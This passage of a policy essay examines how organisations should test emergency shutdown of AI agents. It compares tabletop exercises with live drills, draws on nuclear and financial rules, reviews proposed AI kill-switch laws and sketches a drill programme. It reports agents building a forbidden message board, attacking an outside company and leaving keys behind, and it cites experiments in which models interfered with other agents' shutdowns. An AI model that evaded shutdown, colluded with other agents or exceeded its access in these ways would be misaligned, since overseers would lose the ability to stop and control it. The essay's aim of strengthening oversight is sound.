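Besides disrupting sleep, such drills could make staff slower to respond to real danger. If the company runs one every month and has one real alarm of this kind a year, an engineer who assumes that every alarm is a drill will be right 12 times out of 13. The company can reduce this problem by holding fewer drills and requiring staff to treat every alarm as genuine, but it will then learn more slowly. At four a year, ten drills would take two and a half years. If staff met the limit in all ten, the 95% upper bound on their chance of missing it next time would still be 26%.

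The results also depend on who is on duty. Ten quick decisions by the most experienced engineer are weak evidence of how quickly a new colleague would decide on a holiday weekend, so the organisers should spread the drills across shifts.

### How completed tabletops create false assurance

A company can become more confident in its stop mechanism with each tabletop, even when it has learned nothing about whether the mechanism works. Suppose a board member is 70% sure that it works, then hears a facilitator announce a successful stop in each of four tabletops. She should still be 70% sure, but if she treats each announcement as doubling the odds that the mechanism works, she will be 97% sure after the fourth.

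A falling number of new findings can also make the shutdown plan look almost free of faults when it isn't. Suppose the company's plan has 12 faults, eight of which a discussion could uncover and four of which only a live test could. If each tabletop finds half the remaining discoverable faults, the first finds four, the second two and the third one. The company corrects all seven, which is real progress, but five faults remain, and another tabletop could find only one of them.

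People can also mistake a stipulation for a measurement once it has been copied into other documents, even if nobody lies. Suppose the facilitator says that the agents stopped after ten minutes so that the group can move on to discussing customers. The after-action report includes the ten minutes in its timeline, and someone preparing a presentation for the board then writes "agents stopped in ten minutes", although no one measured a stopping time.

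The same thing can happen when a regulator or insurer asks for proof of preparation. If it asks only how many exercises the company has held, managers have a good reason to choose the cheapest kind. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list emergency response plans separately from technical testing, controls on AI systems and monitoring. Rehearsing the plan deals with only one item on that list, but the record of exercises may make the company look thoroughly prepared.

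The support for this concern comes from reasoning and similar cases, not from a study of AI tabletops. According to Perez's summary, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they make the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. GitLab had similarly misplaced confidence in its untested backups.

Live tests can also give false assurance, as the weekly breaker tests at Salem did. But the record of a live test shows which device operated and when, so a careful reader can see what the test left out. A tabletop report often doesn't separate what the participants discovered from what the facilitator told them.

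Companies could fix this with little effort by listing every stipulation in the after-action report as an untested assumption and naming a person responsible for checking it. Each item would stay open until someone had timed the real process. After two years of quarterly exercises, the imagined company would have eight reports containing the line "Credential revocation within ten minutes: never tested", which the board would find hard to mistake for a pass.

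## How do existing rules combine exercises and live tests?

The American nuclear regulator and the European Union's financial rules both require companies to rehearse emergencies and to operate their safety equipment. These duties are usually separate, so a good exercise doesn't excuse a failed test. The texts on stopping AI systems are much less settled. Some recommend live tests but aren't binding. Others would be binding, but a company might be able to comply without ever triggering its stop mechanism.

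### Nuclear plants and financial firms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to hold emergency exercises under Appendix E to Part 50 of its regulations. Each plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, require tests of the trip breakers, the devices that failed at Salem. In finance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies Regulation SCI to stock exchanges, clearing agencies and other firms that the markets depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms.

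| Duty | How often | What has to happen | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency exercise | Every two years, with drills in between | Plant staff and local authorities respond to a scripted accident | NRC at the plant, FEMA outside it | A formal critique, and a repeat exercise if the NRC can't find that the public would be protected |
| Reactor trip breaker test | Every 62 days, taking the two main breakers in turn | The real breaker opens | Plant staff, with NRC inspectors on site | Staff repair the breaker within hours or shut down the reactor |
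| Regulation SCI recovery test | At least every 12 months | Backup systems run, with key trading firms connected | The firm, subject to SEC examination | No automatic retest, but the SEC can penalise a firm with inadequate plans |
| DORA continuity test | At least yearly, and after substantive changes to important systems | The firm tries out its recovery plans, including a switch to backup systems | Internal auditors review the plans | The firm must correct the faults |
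| DORA threat-led penetration test | Usually every three years, for firms that regulators select | Testers attack live production systems | Financial regulators | The firm gives the regulator its findings and a plan for repairs |

The nuclear entries describe the rules in 2025. That May, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so some of these rules may have changed. The 62-day interval comes from the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, and many plants now set their own intervals under an NRC-approved programme.

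A nuclear exercise is much more demanding than a tabletop. The plant has to send the NRC its scenario at least 60 days in advance, and must vary its scenarios so that staff don't learn to expect a particular accident. But the reactor normally keeps running while the operators handle the imaginary accident on a simulator. A plant could therefore do well in the exercise even if it had a breaker that would stick in a real shutdown.

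The breaker test covers that gap. Under the model specifications, staff must separately test each of the breaker's two opening devices, which the weekly tests at Salem did not do. They can test a main breaker without stopping the reactor because a bypass breaker temporarily carries the current in its place. The designers accepted this added complexity so that operators could test the stop mechanism often.

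Regulation SCI relies mostly on live tests and doesn't expressly require a tabletop exercise. Firms must have plans that are reasonably designed to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and to resume trading by the next business day. An exchange must require the most important trading firms to take part in its tests, because its backup site is of little use if they can't connect to it. It must also coordinate its tests with other exchanges.

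DORA combines exercises and live tests more clearly. It requires firms to test both their crisis communication plans and the switch to backup systems, and it lists scenario-based tests alongside end-to-end tests of the technology. Its requirement to retest after a substantive change is especially useful for software.

### Could a tabletop satisfy the AI texts?

Six texts deal with stopping AI systems. They differ in who must comply with them and in whether a company could do so through discussion alone.

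| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Would a tabletop alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Practices from three US agencies, 16 October 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre guidance, August 2026 | Voluntary | Unlikely to show that the recommended controls work |
| California executive order, 18 September 2026 | Seeks recommendations, with no shutdown duty on companies yet | Not if the final rules keep independent verification |
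| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed federal law | Possibly, if the company also has a switch |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed federal law | Possibly, if the company also has a switch |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but its duties don't apply yet | No, because a separate article requires testing |

The three American agencies are NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. Their ten practices cover training and evaluating powerful AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order directs them to, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

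According to a summary in the National Law Review, the practices concern "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's controls. The term excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. The agencies also define a near-miss, which would give companies a reason to record the forbidden message board that OpenAI's staff found in June 2026, before any agent attacked an outside company.

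The practices recommend drills as part of preparation, and some companies might meet this recommendation with a discussion. But The Vanguard USA, a news site, reports that operators should also "test and red-team" their controls (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) before deploying them. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, which they can't do in a meeting.

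The National Law Review adds that operators should check whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. If OpenAI had done this before resuming its evaluations on 7 July, someone might well have noticed that the agents could build another message board. However, neither summary mentions a fixed interval between tests or a maximum stopping time. A company that has had no incident could test its shutdown only once, before deployment.

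The agencies can't penalise a company for ignoring the practices. The National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will still treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which is plausible but untested. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response to cover AI. MeriTalk reports that NIST may use tabletop exercises, among other methods, to look for gaps, and that it has set no deadlines.

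Gulf News reports that the British guidance covers what a stop should affect, including an agent's network connections. A company would break no law if it listed those connections in a tabletop exercise but never tested cutting them off.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with independent and continuing verification that the shutoffs work. According to Financial Express, the state's four advisers are Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Of the American texts, Newsom's request comes closest to the nuclear approach, because someone other than the company would check the mechanism repeatedly. But the advisers still have to decide what the verifier would do, and an auditor who only reads after-action reports would add little.

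### The two American bills

Representative Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

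The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would then check by audit, remote data or inspection. The fine for violating such an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

This is a serious check on the final step of a shutdown, but it comes after the emergency. The bill doesn't require a company to trigger its switch beforehand. The department could investigate earlier and might require a test in its detailed rules, but it could also accept a description of the switch and the minutes of a tabletop exercise.

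One clause may even discourage testing. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so the 30 days never start for a company that doesn't test its switch and never finds the fault. A duty to test every quarter would remove that advantage.

The bill also limits its definition of an incident to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a company in the same position could argue that the Secretary had no power to order a stop. The government would have a good answer, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the two sides should not have to settle this dispute while the agents are running.

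The bill was in committee in late August, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on PolicyRisk's bill-tracking site. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the company in charge of using it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy rejected that as another delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

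Kennedy's description of his bill mentions no requirement that a company prove its shutdown button works. By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported doubts in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

### The European stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 14 doesn't mention timing the stop. But before companies sell a high-risk system, Article 9 requires them to test that it meets the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14, using metrics they have chosen in advance. A tabletop exercise alone would therefore not satisfy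 Article 9.

The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Whether they apply will depend on a system's purpose rather than its capability, so they may well not cover a frontier developer's research agents.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire proposes a stand-down drill, particularly for defence and critical infrastructure. Staff order a team of agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost their access and are no longer active. Under the proposal, an organisation gives the agents access to its real systems only once it is sure they will stop, so the first drill presumably has to take place on a replica.

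The drill checks access because an agent's reply is weak evidence that it has stopped. The model may produce a message agreeing to stop while the agent software still accepts the model's next command.

Some experimental evidence supports testing agents in groups. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that the models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. They interfered more often when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Telling the models not to interfere reduced interference but didn't eliminate it.

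These controlled experiments don't show how often agents would sabotage a well-designed stop mechanism, but they do suggest how to make the drill harder. An organisation should use as many agents as it plans to deploy and, in some runs, make the shutdown look permanent to them. It should first instruct the agents to stop, then cut off their access. If they stop only when their access ends, the mechanism has worked but the agents have disobeyed the instruction, and both results are worth recording.

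The drill also needs a rule for what counts as a pass. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a standard for military systems. Operators should be able to withdraw an AI system's authority from every process it has delegated work to, within the time the mission allows. Independent records should confirm the result, and people should be able to continue essential work without the AI. In the article's hypothetical example, a logistics system's main screen shows that a stop was acknowledged while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

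For a company with 4,000 agents, a reasonable drill might put 100 of them to work on one large task. Some would start scripts or hand work to others, and engineers would plant a few actions due to run the next morning. The group would pass only if:

- no agent completed a login, tool call or message more than five minutes after the order;
- no other agent restarted the stopped agents or took over their work;
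- the cloud provider's records agreed with the company's own;
- none of the planted actions went ahead;
- staff could complete the urgent part of the task themselves.

Engineers should also search for keys and notes that the group left behind, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Few organisations seem close to this standard. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it had forecast only 60%.

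### An example programme for a frontier developer

Suppose the imagined company with 4,000 agents also trains its own frontier models. It could divide the five links of a shutdown among tabletop exercises, unannounced drills and live tests. The limits below are examples, and a developer would have to adjust them to the damage its agents could do.

| Link | Event | How often | Measured result | Pass mark |
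|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Live test: engineers replay 100 cases of known misbehaviour in a sealed environment | Every quarter, and after changes to the monitor | Number of cases that page someone, and how quickly | 95 within 10 minutes |
| Deciding: authority | Tabletop | Twice a year | Number of different answers to "Who can order the stop?" | 1 |
| Deciding: speed | Unannounced drill: a false alert at a random hour | Four times a year | Time from the page to the order | 30 minutes |
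| Conveying | The same drill, continued to the cloud provider and other outside operators | Four times a year | Time until the last recipient has verified the order and is ready to act | 10 minutes |
| Mechanism acting | Live test on 100 agents, or on the whole fleet | Ten small tests and two full ones a year | Time of the last agent's last action | 5 minutes |
| Confirming | Live test: the 100 agents stay off for 24 hours | After each small test | Actions in the cloud provider's records after the stop | 0 |

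The tabletop can produce a numerical result if the facilitator asks everyone to write down, before anyone speaks, who can order the stop, because people tend to agree with the most senior person once the discussion starts. The rest of the session could deal with harder questions. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends deciding in advance what staff can isolate without breaking the systems customers use, and what it would cost to do nothing.

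Everything else has to be tested live. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when staff last did it "for real rather than on paper". The small live tests would show how long replacement takes for 100 agents at a time. Engineers should choose the agents at random and use different ones each month, because they might otherwise skip the department with the odd database setting.

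Even if every result only just met its limit, a shutdown would take at most 55 minutes from the first misbehaviour the monitor could catch. That would be much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, which took more than five hours from the alert to the first stop. It is also achievable, since Britain's AI Security Institute ended its own runaway evaluation within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review.

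But 55 minutes may still be too long for agents as fast as OpenAI's were in July. For the most serious alerts, the developer could let the monitor pause the agents automatically and have staff decide whether to restart them. The American agencies recommend shutting down the affected agents automatically and pausing similar ones. The unannounced drill would then measure how long a false alarm keeps the agents paused.

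Even if all 12 stops in the first year succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the mechanism's chance of failing next time would be about 22%. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 replayed cases could still miss about 10% of similar cases in the long run, and more if the agents behave in new ways. Once a year, the developer should also let one false alert go through every step to a real stop of 100 agents, in case the steps work separately but fail together.

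The programme also needs consequences for failed tests. The developer could follow the nuclear rule and delay any new high-risk training run until it has repaired all known faults in its stop mechanisms. It could also follow DORA and repeat the relevant test after any substantive change. An outside auditor should choose some of the test dates and agents, and should see any failure before the engineers fix it.

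### Cost, disruption and secrecy

The shutdowns would directly interrupt little of the agents' work. Keeping 100 agents off for 24 hours ten times a year, and stopping all 4,000 for 20 minutes twice a year, would lose about 27,000 agent-hours, less than 0.1% of the 35 million hours the fleet could run in a year. Engineers' time would cost much more, and so would the delay if a failed test held up a training run. But that delay would serve the programme's purpose, because without it the developer would be training powerful agents that it might not be able to stop.

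Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a different risk. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns that companies could meet the government's minimum standard and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a strong objection to a law that only requires companies to have a switch, but a weaker one to a law that requires measured results, since a company that barely meets a five-minute limit has at least shown that it can stop its agents in that time. Companies would still have an incentive to prepare for the test rather than the emergency, so the test dates and the agents tested should be hard to predict.

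Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. That criticism seems unfair, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Disruption to customers is a better reason for caution. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and a hospital shouldn't lose such a tool for a test. Other industries have found ways to limit disruption. Nuclear plants use the bypass breaker, and American securities firms usually hold their joint recovery test on a Saturday, when the markets are closed. An AI developer could begin with its own research agents, which serve no customers. It could then test one small region of its public service at a quiet hour, after moving users there to an earlier model. The AI Kill Switch Act lists such a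 transfer among the measures the department should consider.

Some disruption would remain, because a customer may depend on the newest model in a way neither it nor the developer has noticed. A Saturday test would also reveal little about how a shutdown would affect customers on a Monday morning. The developer may have to accept that it will never test a full public shutdown, and use tabletop simulations with hospitals and banks instead.

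Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of their stop mechanisms secret, because an attacker or a capable agent could use them to avoid the controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt the non-public information that companies give the department from freedom-of-information requests. This would protect those details, but it could also hide repeated test failures from the public.

Under DORA, a financial firm reports its penetration test findings to the authorities but doesn't have to publish them. This is a workable compromise, and an AI developer could do the same with its logs, publishing only the date of each test, the number of agents, the time limit and whether the test succeeded. News of a failure is more sensitive, so the developer might reasonably tell the regulator at once and the public after the repair. A deadline of perhaps 90 days would prevent the developer from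 delaying publication indefinitely.
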